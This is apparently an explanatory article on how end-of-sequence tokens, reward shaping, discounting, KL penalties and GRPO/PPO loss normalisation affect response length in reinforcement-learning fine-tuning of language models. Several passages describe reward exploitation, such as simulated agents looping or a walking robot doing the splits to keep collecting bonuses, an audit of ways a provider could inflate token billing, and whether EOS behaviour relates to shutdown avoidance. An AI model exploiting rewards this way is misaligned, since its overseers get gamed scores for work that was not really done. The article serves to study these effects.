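# End-of-sequence tokens and response-length incentives in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

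## How a language model stops, and what reinforcement learning adds

An end-of-sequence (EOS) token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that ends the model's response. The model produces it the same way it produces words, and the software running the model halts generation when it appears. Since stopping is one of the model's outputs, training can change when it happens. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods that score a system's behaviour and make high-scoring behaviour more likely, acts on the EOS token along with every other token. Models trained this way sometimes write far more or far less than their task calls for. People readily describe such a model as wanting to go on or stop. Whether that description is right depends on what ends when a response ends, and on which part of the training produced the behaviour.

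### Writing one token at a time

A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Given the text so far, a model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. This repeats until the software draws an end-of-sequence (EOS) token or the text reaches a length limit. In the formal treatment in *Large Language Models* (2026), every position after the EOS token holds a dummy "padding" token with probability 1.

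A model that lacks an EOS token is "not usable by itself", in the words of *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), because something has to end the output. The token's probability also has a plain meaning, which *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) derives. For a text y,

P(EOS | y) = P(the whole text is exactly y) / P(the text begins with y).

The probability of the end-of-sequence token is the chance that the text ends at that point, given what the model has written. It is close to zero after "The capital of" but may be high after "The capital of France is Paris."

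Small changes in the probability of stopping can greatly change response length. If that probability were the same, p, at every position, a response would have exactly n tokens, counting the EOS token, with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and the mean length would be 1/p. Halving p from 0.01 to 0.005 would therefore double the mean from 100 tokens to 200, even though the change at each position is only half a percentage point, too small to notice in a single prediction. Lengths would also vary widely. At p = 0.01, about half of all responses would end within 69 tokens, while about one in twenty would run past 300.

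Real models do not stop at a constant rate, so the arithmetic is only a guide, but measurements do link low stopping probabilities to long outputs. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) audits ways a company that sells model access by the token could inflate its customers' bills. Its measurements of stopping probability, averaged over each response, show why these methods stop working beyond a certain strength. They all push the model into the same range of very low stopping probabilities, and combining two of them rarely pushes it further.

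A model can have several EOS tokens. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu et al., 2026) lists them for a range of open models. The base versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.2, which have only learned to predict text, have one. The versions that Meta trained further to follow instructions have three, whose names abbreviate "end of text", "end of message" and "end of turn". Alibaba's Qwen3 has one in its base versions and two after further training. It is therefore better to track the stopping probability, which is the sum of the probabilities of all tokens that would end the response at that point. Tracking a single EOS token can mislead, because its probability may fall while another's rises by the same amount.

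An EOS token is also easy to override. In *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop*, He, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave 500 problems to a small Qwen3 model, which failed on 236. The same model solved 210 of those when it had the reference solution in its prompt. In 93 of the 210 cases, the failed attempt was shorter than the successful one. The researchers removed the EOS token from those 93 failed attempts and let the model with the reference solution continue from the same place. It continued reasoning in 51 cases and reached the right answer in 34. The researchers take this as direct evidence that the model had stopped too early. That claim is a little strong, because the model had the solution when it continued but not when it first stopped. But the experiment does show that deleting the EOS token and running the model again can extend a finished response.

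### Generation as a decision process

Researchers apply reinforcement learning to text by treating generation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes it as follows.

- The state is the prompt plus the text so far: sₜ = (x, y₀ … yₜ₋₁).
- The action is the next token, yₜ.
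- The transition is deterministic. The new state is the old one with the new token on the end, so all the randomness comes from the draw of the token.
- If the action is EOS, the process moves to an absorbing state, which it never leaves and which yields no reward.
- The reward is zero for every token except the last. At the EOS token, the process pays the score of the complete response, R(x, y).

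An episode is one run through this process, here one response to one prompt. The return is the sum of rewards over the episode, which here is R(x, y).

Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the textbook example of a cart that must keep a pole balanced upright. The cart earns 1 point for each step in which the pole stays up, so a long episode earns more than a short one. The basic set-up for language models does not reward length itself, so a 50-token response and a 5,000-token response with equal scores have equal returns. The pole problem's environment ends the episode when the pole falls, whereas a language model ends its own episode by producing an end-of-sequence token. Yang, Jiang and colleagues point to this as a difficulty that classic reinforcement learning does not have, since episode length both results from the model's behaviour and influences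 its training.

A model could in principle keep generating tokens forever. Han and Hu assume that it stops, and in practice developers ensure this by setting a maximum length. A response that reaches the maximum counts as truncated rather than terminated. In the scheme of *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026), for example, the software adds no EOS token to such a response.

A simpler view treats the whole response as a single action. The model receives a prompt, picks one of all possible responses, and receives a score. Lambert calls this the bandit view, after the gambler's problem of choosing which slot machine to play. Stopping is not a separate decision in this view, so a short answer and a long answer are just two different options. The token-level view, unlike the bandit view, lets us ask whether ending the response at a given point scores better than continuing, given what the model has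 already written.

Much practical training mixes the two views. Developers train the scoring network on judgements of whole responses, as in the bandit view, and give its score as a reward only at the EOS token, but the algorithm then optimises token by token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a contradiction.

### Where the score comes from and what it does

Scores come mainly from two sources. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers start by training a model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons in which people say which of two responses they prefer, and use them to fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a single number r. The fit usually sets the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 at σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, so only the difference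 between scores matters. Finally, the language model writes responses to new prompts, and reinforcement learning raises their scores. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. If the people comparing responses favor long ones, the scores can reflect that preference, along with any flaw in the fit.

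Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A program compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or runs code against tests, and sets the reward based on the result. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, made this approach famous. The check usually doesn't depend on length, but a response must contain an answer to be marked correct.

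In both cases the training algorithm belongs to the family of policy gradient methods. "Policy" is the field's word for the model seen as a rule that turns states into probabilities of actions. The update has the form

change in parameters ∝ A × ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the gradient ∇ log π points in the direction that makes the action more likely. The number A is the advantage. It measures how much better the action turned out than some baseline, such as the average outcome from the same state. If A is positive the update makes the action more likely, and if A is negative, less likely. The baseline is there to cut noise: a score of 0.7 is good news on a hard prompt and bad news on an easy one.

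Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind most early RLHF, estimates the baseline with a second network. This value network predicts, at each token, the return still to come. Different tokens in one response can therefore have different advantages, and the EOS token can have its own. PPO also limits the size of its steps. It tracks the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the current model and its probability under the model that wrote the response, and maximises

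min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where ε is a small number and "clip" holds ρ inside the stated range. Once the update has moved a token past the edge of the range in the direction that A calls for, the push on that token drops to zero.

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is common in training on maths and code. It keeps the clipping but drops the value network. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if one of four attempts at a problem is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. Every token in a response, including the EOS token, receives that response's advantage.

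A wrong attempt may contain an arithmetic error in its second line and still end at a sensible place. GRPO lowers the probability of that ending anyway, because it does not separate the tokens that caused the error from the rest. Over many samples these wrong adjustments partly cancel, since sensible endings also occur in correct attempts, but each update still adjusts the probability of the EOS token based on what happened long before it.

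The remaining component is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It penalises the model in training for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. For a sampled token the penalty is typically β log(π/π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the model in training and the reference model give the token, and β sets the penalty's strength. It applies to the EOS token too, so it penalises a model that starts to stop where the reference model rarely stops. PPO implementations mostly subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO usually adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. According to Lambert, many developers who train reasoning models have turned the penalty off.

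### What ends when a response ends

Everyday talk of a model "stopping" runs together at least five events.

| Ending | What brings it about | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| End of a reasoning passage | The model or the software writes a marker that closes the reasoning | The answer, in the same response |
| End of a response | The model produces an EOS token | A tool result or a new message, then another response |
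| End of a turn | The model has finished its side of the exchange for now | The user's next message |
| End of a task | The work reaches its goal, or a person or program gives it up | A new task |
| Shutdown of the system | An operator halts the software or withdraws the model | Nothing, unless an operator starts it again |

An EOS token usually ends the model's response and its turn, but the conversation can still resume.

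Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the reasoning ends before the response does. *ESTAR* (2026) describes a method that relies on this separation. A small classifier monitors the reasoning, and when its confidence that the model can safely stop reaches 0.9, the software inserts the marker that closes the reasoning and has the model write its answer. A training method can therefore shorten the reasoning without changing the probability of an EOS token after the answer.

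In an ordinary chat, the end of the response is also the end of the turn. The software stores the conversation as one text, with markers around each message. In the common format that Lambert describes, the marker that closes the model's message is its EOS token, and the user's next message comes right after it. In a conversation of several turns, most EOS tokens are therefore in the middle of the text.

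When a model uses tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, one turn can contain several responses. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a documentation page for developers using its Claude models, lists the labels returned with each response. One label means that Claude completed its response naturally. Another means that Claude is calling a tool, so the developer's software should run the tool and return the result. Claude then writes again. An AI agent may end hundreds of responses this way before it finishes a long task. Nothing needs to keep running between responses, because the caller sends the full conversation history with every request, as Anthropic explains elsewhere in the documentation.

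Shutdown means halting a server or retiring a model, and an EOS token does neither. The absorbing state in the decision process marks only the end of one episode, though it can be mistaken for something like death because nothing leaves it and it yields no reward. The next prompt starts a new episode with the same model, and a training run on 31,000 prompts includes tens of thousands of these endings. A model's tendency to avoid EOS tokens or produce them early therefore does not show that it avoids or seeks shutdown.

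### Incentive, bias, tendency and preference

A model that writes at great length might do so for quite different reasons, and four terms keep them apart.

A length incentive is a feature of the stated reward that makes the expected return depend on length. One example is a discount factor γ below 1, which multiplies the reward by γ once for each step of delay, so a response of T tokens keeps only γᵀ⁻¹ of its final score. With γ = 0.999, a correct answer keeps about 91% of its reward at 100 tokens and about 37% at 1,000 tokens. Yang, Jiang and colleagues observe that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, which removes this incentive.

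An optimisation bias is a pressure on response length that comes from how the software computes the loss, and it can exist even when the stated reward does not depend on length. Standard GRPO divides each response's loss by its number of tokens. Lambert gives an example of two responses with equal advantage, one 4 tokens long and the other 7. Each token has a weight of 0.25 in the short response and 0.14 in the long one.

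A length tendency is an observed pattern in how long a trained model's responses are, whatever the cause. Yang, Yu and colleagues found one in experiments with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and then adjusts its token probabilities towards those of a teacher model. The update resembles a policy gradient, with the gap between the teacher's and the student's log probabilities replacing the advantage, and it has no explicit length term. Yet the student's responses grew longer during training until many reached the 7,168-token limit. The correct answer often appeared early, followed by repetition.

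The cause was that the student and teacher had learned to stop with different EOS tokens. Whenever the student produced its own, the teacher's low probability for that token counted against it, and the student's probability of producing it at the end of a response fell from roughly 0.8 to nearly zero. The teacher's token had a probability of about 10⁻¹¹ in the student, so the student almost never produced it and had little chance to learn from it. Setting the software to accept either token as a stop changed almost nothing, but when the researchers counted the two tokens as a single action in the training signal, lengths returned to near the teacher's. The mismatch does not explain every such case. In a different model, K2-Horizon, responses lengthened again late in training even after the student had picked up the teacher's token.

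The Qwen3 student kept generating because it could no longer use its only working way to stop. Someone who read only the transcripts could have mistaken this for a length preference, the last of the four. A length preference requires a model to reliably choose longer or shorter trajectories for their length, when other outcomes are equal or when the choice makes another outcome worse, and the student never faced such a choice.

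## Theory of the reward: when stopping is the best action

One way to explain response length is to work out when ending a response earns more reward than continuing it. The basic condition fits in one line of algebra and shows how each extra term in the reward raises or lowers the incentive to stop.

### The stopping condition

Suppose a model has written part of a response. Let p be its stopping probability at this point and S the score for ending here. Let C be the average score if it continues, writing the rest as it currently would. The expected return from this point, V, is

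V = pS + (1 − p)C.

A small increase in the stopping probability p changes V at the rate S − C. An exact policy gradient, computed from true averages rather than a sample of responses, therefore raises p where S is greater than C and lowers it where S is smaller.

Calculating the advantage leads to the same conclusion. With V as the baseline, as in Han and Hu, the advantage of an EOS token is S − V, which equals (1 − p)(S − C). So the gradient favours stopping only when the score for stopping here is higher than the current policy's average score from this point. This describes the update from only one point in one text, and because the network uses the same parameters everywhere, updates for other points can also change this stopping probability.

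If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, then before the model has given any answer, S (the reward for stopping) is 0 and C (the expected reward for continuing) is the model's chance of reaching a correct answer, so the gradient lowers the probability of stopping. Once the model has given a correct answer, S is 1, and C is lower only by the chance that the model spoils the answer by continuing. If that chance is zero, S and C are equal and the reward gives no incentive either way, because without a discount or a per-token penalty, extra tokens matter only if they change the score.

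C depends on what the current model would write next, which may be far from the best possible continuation. A model that cannot find its own mistakes loses little by stopping at its first answer instead of checking its work. If training improves its checking, C rises, and the gradient starts to lower the probability of stopping there.

A length limit also affects C. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the program still checks a response that reaches the limit, so a correct answer already in the text counts. If truncated responses earn 0 instead, C falls as the response nears the limit.

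### Putting a price on tokens

Suppose a model has an answer that is right with probability 0.60, and 500 more tokens of checking would raise this to 0.65. With no discount and no penalty per token, continuing is better by 0.05.

A discount factor γ multiplies the later score by γ⁵⁰⁰. The two options break even when 0.65 γ⁵⁰⁰ = 0.60, so

γ = (0.60 / 0.65)^(1/500) ≈ 0.99984.

With γ = 0.9999, continuing is worth about 0.618, still more than 0.60. With a seemingly mild discount of γ = 0.999, it is worth only 0.394. Yang, Jiang and colleagues describe discounting as a largely unexplored way to regulate length.

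The calculation is simpler with a fixed penalty per token. Checking raises the expected reward by 0.05 and takes 500 tokens, so the break-even penalty is 0.05 / 500 = 0.0001 per token. At twice that penalty, the expected reward is 0.55 for continuing and 0.60 for stopping, so the model should stop.

Controllers that cut off a model's reasoning use the same trade-off. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) defines the utility of stopping as correctness minus a penalty for each token used. Its controller uses the model's internal activations to decide at each step whether to request an answer. *OS-Pruner* (2026) trains a stopping policy to continue only when the expected improvement in the answer exceeds the penalty for the extra tokens.

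Because C covers the whole continuation, the stopping condition accounts for benefits that arrive only after many tokens. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) applies the rule one token at a time in a proof about response length, where a response should grow while the next token adds more expected correctness than its penalty takes away. The proof assumes that each extra token helps no more than the one before, which can be false. In the example above, the first 499 tokens of checking might add nothing, and the last one might reveal an error. A model that considered only the next token would then stop immediately, even at a penalty of 0.00001 per token, although the full check would be worth ten times its total penalty.

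A bonus per token has the opposite effect. If the 500 tokens lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60, a bonus above 0.0001 per token would still make them worth writing. A bonus of 0.0001 per token adds up to 1 over 10,000 tokens, the same reward as for a correct answer.

### When the expected score is negative

Discounting shrinks later scores towards zero, so delay lowers the value of a positive score and raises the value of a negative one. With γ = 0.999, a response that scores −2 is worth −2 if the model stops now, but −1.21 if it stops 500 tokens later with the same score.

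Some training set-ups give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.4. Delaying the answer by 500 tokens, without improving it, discounts this to −0.24. At a 70% chance the expected score is +0.4, and the same delay would lower it by 0.16. The discount thus favours answering quickly when the model is probably right and stalling when it is probably wrong. With rewards of 1 and 0, it never favours stalling.

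A reward model's fit to human comparisons depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score does not change it. The addition also leaves the best policy unchanged when γ = 1, but when γ is below 1, it can turn an incentive for long responses into one for short responses. A developer who discounts reward-model scores therefore has to choose where zero lies, and cannot determine this from the comparison data.

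### The KL penalty as a cost of length

Most reward functions for language models don't explicitly penalize each token, but the KL penalty can have that effect. In the standard RLHF reward, it adds −β log(π/π_ref) to each token's reward (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*).

For a single token this term can be positive, because the model sometimes draws a token to which the reference model assigns a higher probability. Averaged over the model's next-token distribution at a given point, however, the term is −β times the KL divergence there. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only where the two models' probabilities match. The divergence for a whole response is the expected sum of these token-level divergences over its random length (Tang and Munos, 2025, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation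 for RL*), so the penalty stops accumulating when the response ends.

The KL penalty therefore varies from token to token. It is almost zero for text that the trained model and the reference model would write the same way, and larger for a habit the reference model lacks, such as self-checking. If β is 0.01 and the average divergence is 0.01 per token, the penalty is 0.0001 per token, exactly enough to cancel the benefit of checking in the earlier example.

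The penalty also applies to the decision to stop. Let q be the reference model's stopping probability at this point, and let C now include the penalties still to come. With the possible continuations held fixed, the best stopping probability p satisfies

p / (1 − p) = q / (1 − q) × e^((S − C)/β).

Suppose the reference model stops at a given point with probability 0.01, and stopping scores 0.05 higher than continuing. If the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.01, the best stopping probability is about 0.60. If β is 0.05, it is only about 0.027, so the model should usually continue even though stopping scores higher. The KL penalty can therefore preserve a reference model's tendency to write overly long responses.

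In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) argued that the KL penalty gives longer responses a lower reward and could prevent a model from learning to reason at length. To offset this, they added an "exploration reward" of −K/n, where n is the number of tokens and K is a positive constant. They weighted correctness at 0.8 and the exploration reward at 0.2, with γ = 1.

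This reward rises with length, but at a decreasing rate. One more token adds about 0.2K/n², while the KL penalty for another token need not shrink. If K were 100 and the KL penalty 0.0001 per token, the extra reward would exceed the penalty only up to about 450 tokens. The reward still encouraged padding, and in many cases the models learned to earn it by repeating themselves.

The researchers' experiments suggest that the KL penalty matters less than their argument implies. Without the exploration reward, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not develop the searching style of reasoning they wanted. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses to maths problems did grow longer when they were scored only for correctness. A KL penalty discourages length, but a model will still write more if the extra text raises its score enough.

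Whether the KL penalty discourages long responses depends on where the software applies it. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares two versions. When the penalty is part of the reward, as in InstructGPT, the update penalizes each token for its own divergence and for that of every later token, so ending the response avoids the later penalties. When the penalty is a separate term in the loss, as in GRPO, the update penalizes each token only for its own divergence, which gives no incentive to stop. The paper recommends this second version for long reasoning. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) instead adds the later penalties back, so that the update also penalizes early tokens for the divergence they cause later.

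Some evidence suggests that the KL penalty shortens responses in practice. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), responses approached the maximum length under plain PPO but were shorter when a KL penalty was added. A penalty on each token would explain this, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which longer sequences accumulated disproportionately more divergence. But reward models often favour long responses, and the KL penalty also limits how far a model can drift towards exploiting this bias, so the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

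### The shortest of the most accurate policies

Ayoub and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, discounting need not reduce accuracy, even though it makes later rewards worth less. They consider a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, given when the response ends. Let a be a policy's accuracy, L the average length of its correct responses, H the maximum length, and ε = 1 − γ.

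A correct response of T tokens earns γᵀ⁻¹. When ε is small, this is close to 1 − ε(T − 1). Averaging over all responses gives the policy's discounted return:

J = a(1 − ε(L − 1)) + R, where |R| ≤ ½(H − 1)(H − 2)ε².

As γ approaches 1, any gap in accuracy between two policies stays the same size, while the length term shrinks with ε and the remainder R shrinks faster. When γ is close enough to 1, the more accurate policy therefore has the higher expected return. If both are equally accurate, the length term determines the order, and the policy with shorter correct responses has the higher return.

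A policy is "Blackwell optimal" if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Ayoub and colleagues' main theorem is that every Blackwell optimal policy has the highest achievable accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct responses on average.

They then prove that such policies exist if there are only finitely many policies. Each policy's return is a polynomial in γ, and two different polynomials can cross only a finite number of times. The Blackwell discount factor is the last crossing before γ = 1, above which the ranking of the policies no longer changes. In the checking example, which has only two policies, it is the break-even value of 0.99984.

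Ayoub and colleagues use a small decision problem to show the danger of discounting too strongly. The table applies their formulas to example numbers. Policies 1 and 2 always succeed but take three or four steps, while policy 3 takes two steps and succeeds 90% of the time.

| Policy | Success rate | Mean steps | Return at γ = 1 | Return at γ = 0.95 | Return at γ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
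| 1 | 100% | 3.1 | 1.000 | 0.898 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 100% | 3.5 | 1.000 | 0.880 | 0.770 |
| 3 | 90% | 2.0 | 0.900 | 0.855 | 0.810 |

Without a discount, policies 1 and 2 tie. A discount factor of 0.95 breaks the tie in favour of the shorter one. At 0.90, the hasty policy 3 scores highest, although it fails one time in ten. It becomes the best choice once the discount factor falls below about 0.908.

For a language model, the safe range can be much narrower. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the bound on R guarantees an error below 0.01 only when γ is above about 0.99997. The true error may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't provide a practical way to choose γ. Ayoub and colleagues choose it by trial, lowering it as far as they can without losing accuracy in training. In their experiments, this shortened responses with little loss of accuracy.

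The assumption of finitely many policies also matters, because a network can adjust its probabilities by arbitrarily small amounts. Suppose a model can shorten its responses gradually, and the first tokens it cuts are almost useless. At the point of highest accuracy, cutting slightly more reduces accuracy very little but still saves tokens. With any discount factor below 1, the reward is therefore highest when the model cuts slightly too much, although the loss of accuracy may be tiny.

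Ayoub and colleagues respond that developers often deploy models greedily, always choosing the most probable token. Given a length limit, there are only finitely many greedy policies, so a Blackwell discount factor exists for them. They also give an explicit bound on how close to 1 it can be. But the bound depends on the number of possible texts, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ texts of ten tokens. Training also improves a policy that draws tokens at random, and the theorem does not show that the greedy version developers deploy will be the best greedy policy.

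Ayoub and colleagues treat a small fixed penalty per token as equivalent to discounting. Both put accuracy first and length second when the penalty or discount is small enough, but they measure length differently when some responses fail. A failed response earns 0 with or without a discount, so discounting ignores its length, while a fixed penalty applies to every token. If two policies have the same accuracy and equally long correct responses, but one stops after 100 tokens on problems it cannot solve and the other continues for 10,000, discounting ranks them equally and a fixed penalty favours the one that stops earlier.

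### Survival bonuses and step costs

These incentives are familiar from reinforcement learning for games and robots. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) distinguishes survival tasks from goal tasks. Survival tasks, such as balancing a pole, reward the agent for each step it survives. Goal tasks, such as finding the way out of a maze, usually penalize each step until the agent reaches a target. The standard reward for language models resembles that of a goal task, but without the penalty for each step.

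The absorbing state at the end of an episode gives no reward, so the sign of the reward per step strongly affects whether an agent does better by stopping or continuing. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied this in imitation learning, where a classifier rewards an agent for behaving like an expert. One common form of this reward is never negative. In its example, the expert reaches a goal in two steps. An agent could instead take the first step, go back, take it again and then finish. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06, so the reward for imitating the expert favours a worse route.

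Kostrikov and colleagues found that when rewards are mostly negative early in training, agents often end episodes early to avoid further penalties. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) warns of the opposite problem, that an agent may go round in circles when every step can earn a positive reward. Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to learn a reward for the absorbing state too, so that ending an episode is no longer worth zero by default.

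In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a general result for an idealised agent that knows its environment and maximises expected reward. They define death as the point after which the agent perceives nothing and takes no more actions. Death therefore has the same value as a state that gives zero reward forever. If rewards are never negative and some action has a value above zero, the agent avoids actions that lead to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it seeks death. Shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore reverses its behaviour.

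A penalty at every step gives an agent a reason to end the episode, but a discounted penalty at the end gives it a reason to delay ending it.

Developers can create a survival bonus by accident. In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) studied a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random an agent's choices are. The bonus is meant to encourage exploration, but the agent collects it only until the episode ends. In one test, an agent lost 0.05 per step until it reached the end of a short chain. Acting at random initially earned it an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, for a net reward of about 0.09. With the size of the bonus fixed, the agent hardly ever learned to finish. When the researchers changed the task so that reaching the end no longer ended the episode and cut off the bonus, the same algorithm learned to go there.

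An entropy bonus in a language model's reward would favour longer responses, since entropy over a finite set of tokens is never negative. The KL penalty has the opposite effect, favouring shorter responses, because it applies only until the response ends.

### Optimal policies and trained networks

All these results concern the best policy under a given reward. They do not establish a trained network's goals, or even predict its behaviour. Training uses samples and runs for a limited time, and it can stall far from the best policy. Martin and colleagues caution that practical agents may behave differently from their idealised ones.

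Observing that a model stops after its first answer is not enough to determine why it learned to do so. The cause might be a discount, a per-token penalty or a KL penalty. It is also possible that the reward had no length incentive and the model could not improve its answers by continuing.

Economists use a discount factor to describe how far a person prefers rewards now to rewards later. In reinforcement learning, the factor is often a setting that the user tunes, partly because it makes the calculations behave well, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Training a language model with γ = 0.9999 makes late scores count for less in the updates, but it does not make the model impatient. When someone uses the finished model, it normally receives no score to discount, and it produces tokens using the probabilities it learned in training.

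Those probabilities can also outlast the incentive that shaped them. Yu and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk, with an entropy bonus that shrank during training. After about a million training steps, the robot began doing the splits and staying on the ground, which prolonged its episodes and let it collect the bonus. By two million steps the bonus was very small, but the robot was still doing the splits and took a long time to recover.

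## Theory of the loss function: how averaging over tokens affects length

Training can change response length even when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of length. Each update combines the gradients from thousands of tokens, and some ways of combining them give a token less weight when it belongs to a long response.

### Dividing by the length of the response

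Standard GRPO samples G responses to a prompt and maximises

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ),

where Tᵢ is the number of tokens in response i, Aᵢ is its advantage, and ρᵢₜ is PPO's probability ratio for token t. On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. Leaving out the factor 1/G, which all responses share, each token in response i then has a weight of Aᵢ/Tᵢ.

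Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified the factor 1/Tᵢ as a source of length bias. Dividing by length gives each token less weight in a longer response. Training therefore reinforces the tokens of correct answers, which have positive advantages, more strongly when the answer is short, and penalises the tokens of incorrect answers, which have negative advantages, less when the answer is long. This should favour short correct answers and long incorrect ones.

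The policy gradient does not divide by response length. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Liu, Chen and colleagues show that the gradient of the expected reward multiplies every term by the full advantage. Dividing each response's terms by that response's length changes the direction of the step, whereas dividing all the terms by one constant would change only its size.

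For example, suppose two of four responses are right. The mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right responses have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. One wrong response has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Under GRPO, each token has a weight of −0.01 in the short response and −0.001 in the long one. That includes the EOS token, so the update pushes down the probability of the short response's EOS token ten times as hard as the long one's. If the two right responses also have 100 and 1,000 tokens, their token weights are +0.01 and +0.001, and the update pushes up the probability of the short response's EOS token ten times as hard.

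### Two other divisors

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It replaces Tᵢ with a constant, such as the maximum response length. It also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, makes a similar criticism. When every response has the same total weight, each token in a long response has little weight. The model then learns slowly from good long reasoning, and the penalty for repetition and gibberish in bad long responses is too weak. DAPO divides the group's summed token loss by its total number of tokens, 2,200 in the example. This is the same as dividing each response's summed loss by the group's average length, 550, and then averaging over the four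 responses.

The table compares the three rules. It keeps the advantages at ±1 and uses 1,000 as Dr. GRPO's constant.

| Divisor | Weight per token, 100-token response | Weight per token, 1,000-token response | Total weight, 100-token response | Total weight, 1,000-token response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own length (GRPO) | ±0.01 | ±0.001 | ±1 | ±1 |
| Constant (Dr. GRPO) | ±0.001 | ±0.001 | ±0.1 | ±1 |
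| Group's average length (DAPO) | ±0.0018 | ±0.0018 | ±0.18 | ±1.82 |

DAPO's rule still depends slightly on length, because a long response raises its group's total token count. In a group of 16 responses with 1,000 tokens each, lengthening one response to 2,000 tokens lowers the weight of every token in the group by about 6%.

### From token weights to the decision to stop

Lowering the probability of an EOS token does not always make responses longer, because the same update may also lower the probability of the tokens that would have continued the response.

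Suppose a model has made an error that it will not recover from. At token 100 it stops half the time, and otherwise it continues to 1,000 tokens. Both responses are wrong, so S and C, the scores for stopping and continuing, are equal, and an exact policy gradient leaves the stopping probability alone. In the samples that stop here, the update pushes the EOS token down. In the samples that continue, it pushes down the next word, which indirectly raises the EOS token. The average push on stopping is

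p(1 − p)(w_stop − w_continue),

where p is the stopping probability and the w's are the weights per token. (The push acts on the network's raw score for stopping, which the software then converts into a probability.) With a constant divisor or DAPO's rule the two weights are essentially equal, and the push is zero. With GRPO's it is 0.25 × (−0.01 + 0.001) = −0.00225, so the model learns to continue a response that is already lost. If both responses were right, the push would be +0.00225 and the model would learn to stop.

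This is the clearest form of the bias, since the extra 900 tokens don't change the score. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers ran longer than right ones under GRPO's averaging, which fits this bias. The pattern could also arise because hard problems need longer answers and are more often answered wrongly.

While the outcome is still open, the effect depends on which responses tend to succeed. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes training a model to find objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have positive advantages, and GRPO's division by response length gave each of their tokens more weight. The model therefore drifted towards listing fewer objects, whereas on maths problems the same division can lengthen wrong answers.

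### The same division in PPO code

PPO's published formula sums over the tokens of a response without dividing by their number. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined the PPO loss in five open-source repositories (trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) and found that all five normalised it by response length. This practice predates GRPO.

The bias does not appear in the PPO formula. The researchers suspect that it came from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining software packs text into blocks of a fixed size, so averaging over a block divides the loss by a constant. When the same code is applied to responses of varying length, it divides by the length of each response, which the model controls.

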